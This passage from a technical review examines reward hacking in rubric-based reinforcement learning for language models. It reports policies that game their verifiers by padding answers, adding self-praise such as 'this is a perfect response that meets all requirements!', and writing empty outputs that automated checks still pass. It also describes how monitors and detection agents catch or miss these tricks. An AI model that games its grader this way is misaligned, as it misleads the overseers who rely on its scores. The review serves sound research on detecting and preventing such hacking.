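$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

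The sums run over every item for all 300 questions. For item $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits the item now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it.

Suppose the bus letter's rubric weights the word limit at 4, naming the route at 5, citing local facts at 3 and a formal tone at 2. At the previous check the verifier credited only the word limit, and now it credits all four. The three judges agree that the letter names the route and that it cites no local facts, and two of them find it too informal. For this letter alone, the rate is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30%. The calculation excludes the word limit because its credit isn't new. The tone counts only in the denominator because one judge accepted it. If a majority of judges were enough to reject an item, the rate would be 50%.

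| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with the judges before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stays at 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stays at 19–28% |

The exploitation rate can rise without false credit becoming more common. If the verifier wrongly credits 40 points of weight in every interval while real progress falls from 60 points to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. In these runs, however, GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the judges' reward had levelled off, so false credit was building up. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher rewards from the judges, but their exploitation rates still rose by about the same 25 percentage points in medicine.

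The policies did improve at first. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

*Rubric Dropout* reports a steeper decline for another policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded answers to questions outside the training data. In medicine, the verifier's score climbed to 72% while Claude's peaked at 31.2% and then fell. In science, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, and late in training every response reached the length limit. When a random half of the criteria were left out of the reward at each step, the fall in science was 16.4 points, so this method slows the exploitation but doesn't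 stop it.

These findings depend on how reliable the judges are. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader with medical and science experts on about 3,200 yes/no labels per domain. The judges' macro-F1 was between 0.79 and 0.81, while GPT-4o-mini's was 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both, within the judges' range. So when the judges reject an item that GPT-OSS-120B credits, it isn't clear which is wrong, and GPT-OSS-120B's rates of 15% to 28% may include many defensible verdicts.

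The contrast between the two verifiers is more convincing. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts only slightly less than GPT-OSS-120B did, but its exploitation rate ended up roughly three to four times as high. Each setting had only one training run, though, and the experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy either verifier.

### Three kinds of mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of false credit. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote a sentence on why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into groups. The cases are medical and scientific, so the examples in this table apply the same errors to the bus letter.

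| Mistake | Share of cases | Checklist item | Letter that wrongly gets a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met compound item | 36.0% | Names the route and says what the council should do | Names the route but asks for nothing |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Says that the route would help people who don't drive | Mentions a retirement home two miles from the nearest stop |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Says how many people would use the route | Says that buses are popular in the city |

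The first mistake is surprising because, under the grading prompt, the verifier should answer yes only if the response meets every part of an item. The one exception is that when an item gives examples after words such as "including", the response doesn't need all of them. Under that rule, if an item requires the letter to mention "important stops, including the hospital", it's unclear whether the hospital is compulsory. Checklist writers can prevent this confusion by avoiding those words.

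With the second mistake, the verifier's reading is sometimes the more sensible one. The writer of a persuasive letter may mention the retirement home and leave the council to draw the conclusion. But in about half of these cases, the response makes the required claim without the required reason or qualification, so the credit is harder to justify. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses unsupported credit by making an item's points depend partly on the content that supports it.

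GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than quirks of one model. However, they told GPT-5.4 that the verifier had been fooled and asked it why, so the analysis could not detect errors by the judges.

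### Whether a partial grade would help

A three-level verifier can give a half-met compound item the middle grade. This reduces the exploitation if a yes/no verifier would have passed the item, but rewards it if a yes/no verifier would have failed the item.

Suppose a lenient yes/no verifier passes 95% of letters that meet both halves of an item and 60% of those that meet only one. Adding the missing half then raises the average verdict by 0.35. A perfect three-level verifier would give 0.5 for one half and 1 for both, so the gain would be 0.5 and the policy would have a stronger incentive to add the missing half. But if a strict yes/no verifier passes only 10% of half-met items, the gain is 0.85. Switching to three levels reduces it to 0.5, and the policy may then learn to meet only half of each item.

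Most judges in MCJudgeBench were lenient with half-met items. A real three-level verifier may be too, which could leave the missing half worth even less than 0.35. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* adds that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers. If an item asks for the route's cost and the letter states a wrong figure, a verifier may well give half a point just for including a figure.

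Mahmoud and colleagues used only yes/no verdicts, so the effect of a middle grade on exploitation is untested. The closest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which grades groups of medical criteria as single items, in effect very large compound items. The paper trained Qwen3-4B with yes/no verdicts on the groups and, separately, with four levels of credit. It then scored both policies on appropriateness, using physician-written criteria not used in training. Averaged over three runs each, the yes/no policy scored 36.8 and the four-level policy 36.3, so partial credit made no clear difference.

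A middle grade might at least make exploitation easier to detect. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) recommends scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 because yes/no verdicts hide any change that doesn't cross the pass mark, such as letters going from slightly informal to full of slang.

Cole tested this with seven criteria on two sets of mathematics and science problems, stretching the scores on one criterion at a time towards or away from the pass mark. None of the 14 changes showed up in yes/no verdicts, but all of them did with three levels. However, Cole constructed these changes by altering fitted scores, and did not compare policies trained on the two scales. Cole also proves that no scale, however fine, can expose a trick that raises every criterion just as a real improvement would.

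### When the rubric leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from a medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. Three judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

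| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In one example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained in the usual way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in the text.

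Some of the preference for the untrained model may come from the judges' instructions. Judges without a rubric are told to rate conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall rating, and to score an answer with many items and several mistakes below a short, accurate one. These instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they penalize the kind of answer the policy had learned to write.

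Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Eat Your Precision* how much the prompt can matter. They trained the same model on the same medical questions with a different verifier. With the standard reward, the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model under Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, so the finding repeats. But a model trained with one of the alternative rewards won 20.7% under that prompt and 88.6% under another. They didn't report the standard-reward model's score under the second prompt, so it's unknown how far its 3.1% would rise.

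The effect is also weaker in science, where the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric and its overall rating fell by 0.31, compared with about 1 in medicine. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the overall rating fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science. A stronger verifier therefore reduces the drop in rating considerably, even though it can't add anything to the rubric.

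### Why the policy pads its answers

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that mostly reward including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding something, such as an error or an invented claim. Listing what a good letter about a bus route should contain is much easier than listing everything that could spoil it.

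During training, answers came to satisfy more of the inclusion items (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the avoidance items (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The rate for specific factual statements, which carry half of the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more inclusion items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of items satisfied. This suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims, not from making each claim less carefully.

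Mahmoud and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish the cause. The check on HealthBench doesn't establish it either. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoidance, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 there. Their balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the rating didn't see them.

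*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive more directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. The paper attributes this to adding up separate scores, which lets gains on some items offset losses on others, rather than to missing items.

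To test this explanation, the paper grouped the criteria without changing their wording. Appropriateness had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0 under the usual sum, but with grouping it fell only to 34.9. The way scores are combined therefore matters, since changing it recovered about a third of the loss. Adding failure conditions to the groups raised the score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's, so incomplete rubrics could account for much of the remaining loss.

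Half of ACE-RL's reward depends on length, a defense that these medical experiments lack. If the target had been the untrained model's 2,086 characters, growing to 5,778 would have lowered the total reward by about 0.27, while the policy's 0.135 gain in rubric score would have added only about 0.07. But a policy can still fill the permitted length with the wrong content. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was only 27.1.

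### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading answers with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

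$\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. As the policy learns to cover the rubric's points without being given the rubric, $\Delta$ moves towards zero. If it learns to exploit the verifier instead, the answers it writes without the rubric stop becoming more like those it writes with it, and $\Delta$ stalls or falls again.

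The answers written with the rubric are a good standard of comparison, at least by the rubric's measure. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the judges gave them an average reward of 0.75 before training, compared with 0.25 for ordinary answers. The reward for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the run.

Within each of the four runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the judges' reward was 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence that $\Delta$ tracks the judges' reward. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the judges' reward. The verifier's reward always peaked at or near the end, so it never gave a reason to stop training early.

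Stopping on time gained little, however. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of three sizes, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of the judges' reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the verifier's reward.

The signal also can't detect the second route, because its ideal is an answer written to the rubric. $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of the GPT-OSS-120B runs, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model.

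### Updating the rubric during training

If a rubric can't list every fault in advance, one solution is to add them as they appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the rubric for that step. Some of these discourage padding, for example by requiring that the response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

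They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday requests with rubrics that people had written, graded yes or no:

| Test (win rate, %) | Untrained | Fixed rubrics | Updated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Updating the rubrics helps on all three measures, but correcting for length (second row) removes the whole gain from fixed rubrics and most of the gain from updated ones. On the length-corrected measure, adding RLCF's fixed, general criteria to the rubrics did about as well as updating them (30.3), but it did worse on the other two (44.4 and 53.8).

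Other methods revise the rubric in different ways:

- DR Tulu, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes it, keeps writing negative rules for exploits that appear during training.
- *AMARIS* (2026) keeps one set of criteria permanently and revises a second set after checking for signs of exploitation. It advises against drastic changes while the policy is learning well.
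- *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewrites penalties that have stopped separating responses, so that partial or subtle versions of the same fault also trigger them.

The third method resembles a middle grade for misbehavior, except that a partial fault costs the full penalty.

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rubric updates during training respond only to faults the policy has already produced. It simulates exploitation before training and repairs the rubric to catch the faults this exposes. That seems a sensible first step, but a simulation can miss tricks that a policy later finds, such as self-praise and other stylistic appeals to the verifier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as a common problem.

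### Penalizing unnecessary content

Ryu and colleagues compared several remedies using the same policy, medical questions and verifier. Coverage is the weighted share of the rubric that answers satisfy. Precision is the share of sentences that GPT-5.4 rated as both necessary and correct.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
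| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Holistic comparison, no coverage score | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The three changes to the rubric barely help. One of the added general criteria requires every part of the answer to be necessary, but it is only one yes/no item among many. OnlineRubrics does much worse here than in its own paper. The rubrics, questions and control responses all differ, and the judges' prompt here penalizes padding, whereas plain AlpacaEval tends to favor longer answers.

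FORK, Ryu and colleagues' own method, changes the reward instead. It divides the answer into sentences and splits one point per criterion among the sentences that address it, so ten sentences that repeat the same content get a tenth of a point each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the verifier sets. The reward then combines precision with coverage (also called recall). The simplest version uses their F1 score.

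Suppose a ten-sentence letter covers 80% of its rubric, and six of its sentences are necessary and correct, for a precision of 0.6. FORK's reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, $2(0.6)(0.8)/(0.6 + 0.8)$, or 0.69. Ten more sentences, only one of them useful, might raise coverage to 90% but would lower precision to 7/20, or 0.35. The standard reward would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, but FORK's would fall to 0.50.

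FORK is the most successful remedy in the comparison, but it uses the rubric to decide what is necessary, so it counts useful sentences as padding if no criterion covers them. The holistic comparison comes close to FORK in preference, although its policy covers less of the rubric. Both rewards resemble the final test, which favors accurate answers without padding, so their lead over the other methods may be somewhat exaggerated.

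Most of this evidence is medical, so it is uncertain how much of it applies to instruction following. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its experiment in four domains with the usual sum of yes/no verdicts. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges working without a rubric also preferred the trained policy's writing in nearly every comparison that had a clear winner. The paper suggests that policies trained on writing may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but it leaves the question open.

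## Biases in the verifier that policies discover during training

While developing RIFL, He and colleagues at Meta noticed that their policy had begun to add sentences such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers. These sentences did nothing for the user, but the verifier gave undeserved rewards to responses that contained them. Padding the bus letter with extra facts gives the verifier something to match against the checklist, whereas self-praise raises the reward only if the verifier is biased towards responses that claim success.

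### Meta's remedy for self-praise

He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without odd artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and complete, with a last sentence that isn't cut off.

The second criterion exists because self-evaluation can continue until the response hits its length limit. In one example, a user asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with an ordinary Llama 4 Maverick as its verifier wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation points, announced a correction, and then repeated the whole invitation several times with small changes.

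Under RIFL's all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either of the two criteria gets no reward. The criteria would have much less effect if the reward were an average of the verdicts. Suppose the bus letter has five constraints plus these two criteria. If the verifier flags the self-praise, the letter loses 1/7 of the maximum reward, but it gains 1/7 for each other verdict that the praise wrongly changes from no to yes. Praise that changes two such verdicts therefore still raises the reward by 1/7.

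The evidence that the remedy works consists of examples. In one, a teacher asks for five jokes about the numbers up to ten, with about half of the jokes involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the extra criteria followed each joke with a note on which requirements it met, assured the teacher that the set was suitable, and then revised and repeated it. The policy trained with them wrote only the five jokes. But its answer doesn't clearly follow the instruction better, since all five jokes involve fruit or vegetables, compared with four of the five in the other policy's first set. Similarly, the policy trained with Meta's fine-tuned verifier wrote a birthday invitation that had no commentary but contained ten exclamation points.

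He et al. say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but give no rates of self-praise with and without the criteria. They also credit the fine-tuned verifier with reducing the problem, so the two effects are hard to separate. The verifier that applies the criteria may itself be susceptible to praise, and a short claim of success might not count as "very verbose."

### CHERRL: planting a bias on purpose

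An ordinary training run is a poor place to study such biases. A real verifier has several at once, nobody knows the true quality of every response, and it is hard to tell when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment with a bias that the researchers choose themselves. One verifier grades each response against its rubric and produces a clean score between 0 and 1. A second verifier looks only for a planted feature, and the response gets a bonus if it has it:

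$$R = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A bus letter with a clean score of 0.625 would get 1.125 with the feature, more than a perfect letter without it.

The four features are favored words (such as "empower"), a particular three-part format, self-praise, and a warm tone with blessings or reassuring closing phrases. Each run has only one of these features. The policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both verifiers are Qwen3.5-27B. Half the runs use instruction-following data from VerIF, and the rest use medical questions from HealthBench.

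The clean score leaves out the bonus but still includes any biases that Qwen3.5-27B already has. Two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 training steps using the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean scores by 0.095 on average. That is reasonably close, but the average covers a mix of responses, and the error could be larger on one kind, such as those with self-praise.

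### When the hacking begins

CHERRL uses two measures to determine when hacking begins. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. The feature adds exactly 0.5 to a response's reward, so this gap is half the share of responses that have the feature. The second is how common the feature is among responses with a reward of at least 0.99.

Onset is the first step at which the feature's shares of all responses and of high-scoring responses, each smoothed over five steps, both reach their thresholds. The paper uses twelve pairs of thresholds, ranging from 16% to 24% for all responses and from 15% to 30% for high-scoring ones. It reports the most common onset across these pairs, with a range from the earliest to the latest.

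| Planted feature | Onset in instruction following (range) | Onset in medicine (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Favored words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Format | 301 (301–443) | None |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |
| Tone | None | 68 (68–79) |

Neither measure requires the clean score to fall, so onset is the point when the feature becomes common, which may come before any loss of quality. The high-scoring group is also biased towards responses with the feature, because those responses need a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while others need 0.99. In the runs with favored words and self-praise, however, the reward kept rising after onset while the clean score leveled off or fell.

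The paper suggests that the two runs without hacking may have ended too soon. Warm closing phrases are rare in answers to VerIF's instructions, and rigid formats are rare in medical answers, so the policy had few chances to discover the bonus. A run without hacking therefore doesn't show that the verifier is unbiased.

Tests after training show how much the planted biases cost:

| Training on VerIF's data | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
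|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Favored words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

Programs check the 58 constraint types in this version of IFBench, so self-praise can't influence the score. The benchmark has 300 prompts, so the 1.6-point gain from clean training could easily be due to chance. The self-praise policy met the instructions on about 29 fewer prompts than the cleanly trained one, which is much harder to attribute to chance. It also did worst of the hacked policies on the medical benchmark HealthBench, scoring 36.1, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 42.8 before training.

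Yet the self-praise policy has the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. The paper suggests that the Arena-Hard judge may favor some of the same features that the planted bonus rewards. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have picked the policy that was worst at following instructions.

### Which biases policies find first

The paper's first finding is that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature already accompanies good answers. To measure this, it calls a response good if its clean score is above 0.5, and calculates an odds ratio over the first 60 steps:

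$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}/(1 - p_{\text{good}})}{p_{\text{poor}}/(1 - p_{\text{poor}})}$$

$p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good responses that have the feature, and $p_{\text{poor}}$ is the share of all other responses that have it. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good responses. If 10% of good letters and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds ratio would be about 0.54.

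In instruction following, the ratios were 1.09 for favored words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. In medicine, they were 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for favored words and 0.57 for self-praise. In both domains, the order of the ratios matches the order of onset. The proposed explanation, which is sensible, is that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, the clean score already makes it more common, so the bonus applies to more answers. This also fits Egashira and colleagues' experiments, in which a rare trigger usually died out if it accompanied wrong answers.

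But six runs are few, and the paper's follow-up weakens the pattern. The runs for format in instruction following and favored words in medicine were repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. With both bonuses, format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), so hacking should have appeared there first, but it appeared more than 180 steps later. A simpler explanation for some of the differences is how often the policy produces the feature at the start of training, which is also how the paper explains the two runs without hacking.

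The second finding is that a bias spreads faster if the policy can easily produce the feature. In five of the six hacked runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format in instruction following, where the share took about 140 steps just to rise from 20% to 30%. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the favored words every time, the tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

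This is plausible, but it rests on one slow run. Many of VerIF's instructions also set format constraints, and a response can't always satisfy both those and the three-part structure. The clean score may have discouraged the format even if the policy was able to produce it.

### How far a planted bonus resembles a real bias

A bonus of 0.5 is large for an averaged checklist, where a real bias would have to change half of the verdicts from not met to fully met to have the same effect. But under an all-or-nothing reward like RIFL's, a single wrong verdict can add a full point to the reward, so a real bias could produce an effect that large.

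Reducing the bonus to 0.3 delayed the onset for favored words in medicine from step 91 to 133, and raising it to 1 brought it forward to step 70. For format in instruction following, the onsets were 316, 301 and 262 as the bonus rose. The definition of onset may explain much of the trend for format. With a gap threshold of 0.10, for example, the feature has to appear in 33% of responses when the bonus is 0.3 but in only 10% when the bonus is 1. The format's share reached 20% at almost the same step with all three bonuses (171, 171 and 169).

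No run in CHERRL had a bonus below 0.3, so the results don't show that small biases are safe. Small biases may well be unsafe, because GRPO magnifies tiny differences when the rewards in a group are otherwise tied.

A real bias works through the verdicts, which limits how much reward it can add. Self-praise can raise a letter's score from 0.625 to at most 1, and it adds nothing to a letter that already has full marks. CHERRL's planted bonus adds 0.5 to both, so the incentive remains as the policy improves. The bonus is also very consistent, whereas self-praise may sway a real verifier on some items and not on others. CHERRL therefore probably makes hacking faster and easier to see than it would be in practice. The order in which biases appear may carry over to practice better than the timing does.

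Some verifiers may not naturally favor self-praise. In CHERRL's early training steps, self-praise was less common in responses with good clean scores, which suggests that Qwen3.5-27B didn't favor it much without the bonus. Meta's policy, however, discovered self-praise even though nobody had planted a bias toward it.

### Traps for shortcuts

*IFDecorator* looks for shortcuts with trap instructions, which Guo and colleagues call trip wires. Each trap invites a particular shortcut, and a program checks whether the response takes it. The traps cover four patterns: copying a placeholder such as "[name]" instead of filling it in, writing list entries with no content, repeating something trivial to reach a required count, and copying section markers literally. The hack rate is the share of traps on which the response shows at least one of these patterns.

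The results never affect the reward. If they did, the policy could learn to avoid the four patterns and find others, and the hack rate would stop being informative.

The traps only measure hacking. To reduce it, Guo and colleagues use IntentCheck, a separate check on whether a response does what the user wanted. A response must pass this check and all the others to earn any reward. They report that IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, and that a 7-billion-parameter model doing the checking reduced hacking nearly as much as a 32-billion-parameter one. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not solve the problem.

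When programs alone supplied the reward, the hack rate rose as high as 65.7%. One policy trained without IntentCheck was asked to name the sentiment of a restaurant review and put at least two parts of its answer in italics. It replied "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY". IFEval's programs also accept such answers, so training without IntentCheck gave an IFEval score of 90.0%, higher than the 83.7% of the finished 7-billion-parameter policy.

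The four patterns mostly exploit programs, so the traps reveal little about biases in a language model's verdicts. A bus letter that ended with self-praise would pass all the traps. A trap for self-praise could use an impossible request, such as one for a 50-word letter that quotes a 60-word passage in full, and check whether the response includes a claim of success.

### Limiting what the verifier sees

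Yu and colleagues try to prevent false credit by giving the verifier in RLR3 as little information as possible. Their policies answer questions about images, but the verifier never sees the images. If it did, it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gives one. For criteria that a program can check, the verifier doesn't see the correct answer either. It copies the relevant value from the response, and the program compares that value with the correct answer.

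To test these limits, they took 1,000 ordinary responses and had a language model write 1,000 faulty ones, 250 of each kind. The adversarial ones use tricks such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon. The last four columns give the rate of false credit:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
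| Verifier sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Verifier sees the correct answers | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program compares the answers | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The verifier's accuracy on ordinary responses is nearly the same in every row, and highest without the program. A developer who tested it only on those responses would see no reason to hide anything from it. But on responses without a final answer, hiding the correct answers removes about a quarter of the false credit. Differences of a point or less in the table are too small to mean much.

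*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language model verifiers can credit answers with almost no content. Yu and colleagues' newer results show that verifiers still credit some answers that never reach a conclusion. RLR3's verifier gives false credit in 18% of adversarial cases, even with all its limits in place. This test covers only the verifier, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained with these limits hacks the reward less.

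Some of this could transfer to a text checklist. To check the bus letter's closing phrase, a model could copy out the last line and a program could compare it with the required words. A boast elsewhere in the letter would then be unlikely to affect the verdict. Verdicts on tone and persuasion are harder to protect because the verifier has to read the whole letter to judge them.

### Finding the onset in training logs

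CHERRL's known onsets can also be used to test methods for detecting hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents an agent that searches a log of the training run. The log contains the rubrics and each step's prompts, responses and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses.

In successful searches, the agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses what has changed, and counts how often the suspected feature appears at different training steps. It then looks more closely at the steps around the point where the count rises. In the instruction-following run with favored words, for example, it can notice that "empower" keeps appearing in high-scoring responses and trace the pattern back to where it began.

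The paper tested the agent on the six runs with hacking and compared it with general-purpose coding agents and a simpler monitor that reads three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
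| Simple monitor | 217 (three runs) | 3 |

The agent's average error is 20 steps. Of its 120 steps of total error, 82 come from the format run, where the hacking developed gradually and the range of possible onsets is 142 steps wide. The comparison with Claude Code on the same model suggests that the search procedure helps. Each search costs about five cents. Giving the simple monitor the rewards didn't help, and it still missed three runs.

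The agent can identify roughly when a problem began but misdiagnose its cause. In the medical run with favored words, it placed the onset at step 86, close to the true step 91, but labeled the problem as growing length, even though its evidence included the planted phrase "feel free". A developer who responded by penalizing long answers would have left the bias in place.

It also works on a finished log, so the results don't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training. All six test runs contained hacking, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The two runs in which the policy never found the planted feature were an obvious place to start measuring that rate.

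## What happens when one model both writes and grades

A verifier that stays fixed during training keeps the same biases, even if the policy learns to exploit them. If the policy grades its own responses, training can make the biases worse. Developers still have a reason to try this, because a separate verifier needs extra compute. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 32 GPUs while 32 more ran the verifier. When the policy did the grading, they needed only 32 GPUs in total, and each training step took 25% to 35% less time. Self-grading is also an option for developers who have no stronger model to use as a verifier.

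One model can both write and grade responses in two ways. The verifier can be a frozen copy of the starting model, or it can share the policy's weights and so change with every update. Only sharing weights avoids running a second model, because a frozen copy has to run alongside the policy.

### Grading by a copy of the starting model

Chen and colleagues report that ACE-RL raised Qwen3-4B's WritingBench score from 72.43 to 81.76 when Qwen3-4B also served as the verifier. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the verifier, the score rose to 82.56, so self-grading produced 92% of the gain achieved with the larger model.

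The paper doesn't say whether the verifier's weights changed during the run, but the verifier was probably a frozen copy. The results list it only as Qwen3-4B, the same name used for the verifier when the policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that case, the verifier must have been a separate model.

By contrast, Dash and colleagues found that grading with a frozen copy of Command R7B left the policy's IFEval score unchanged. Both runs lasted 200 steps and used checklists from a much larger model, so neither run length nor the source of the checklists explains the difference.

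ACE-RL's length reward might explain why its self-graded policy improved. This reward makes up half of the total, so the policy can learn to write the right amount even if the verdicts are poor. On WritingBench's criteria for specific requirements, the self-graded policy gained 9.2 points on length, 8.1 on style and 4.5 on format. Command R7B, by contrast, had to judge lengths and keywords itself, and language models are bad at counting.

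The tests also differ. A generally fuller answer may score higher with WritingBench's grader but not with IFEval's programs.

Command R7B may also be the weaker verifier. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between how well models perform a task and how well they judge the outcomes of their own attempts. But *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to assess their own work without a known answer. The prompts may matter too, since only ACE-RL's requires a written analysis before each grade.

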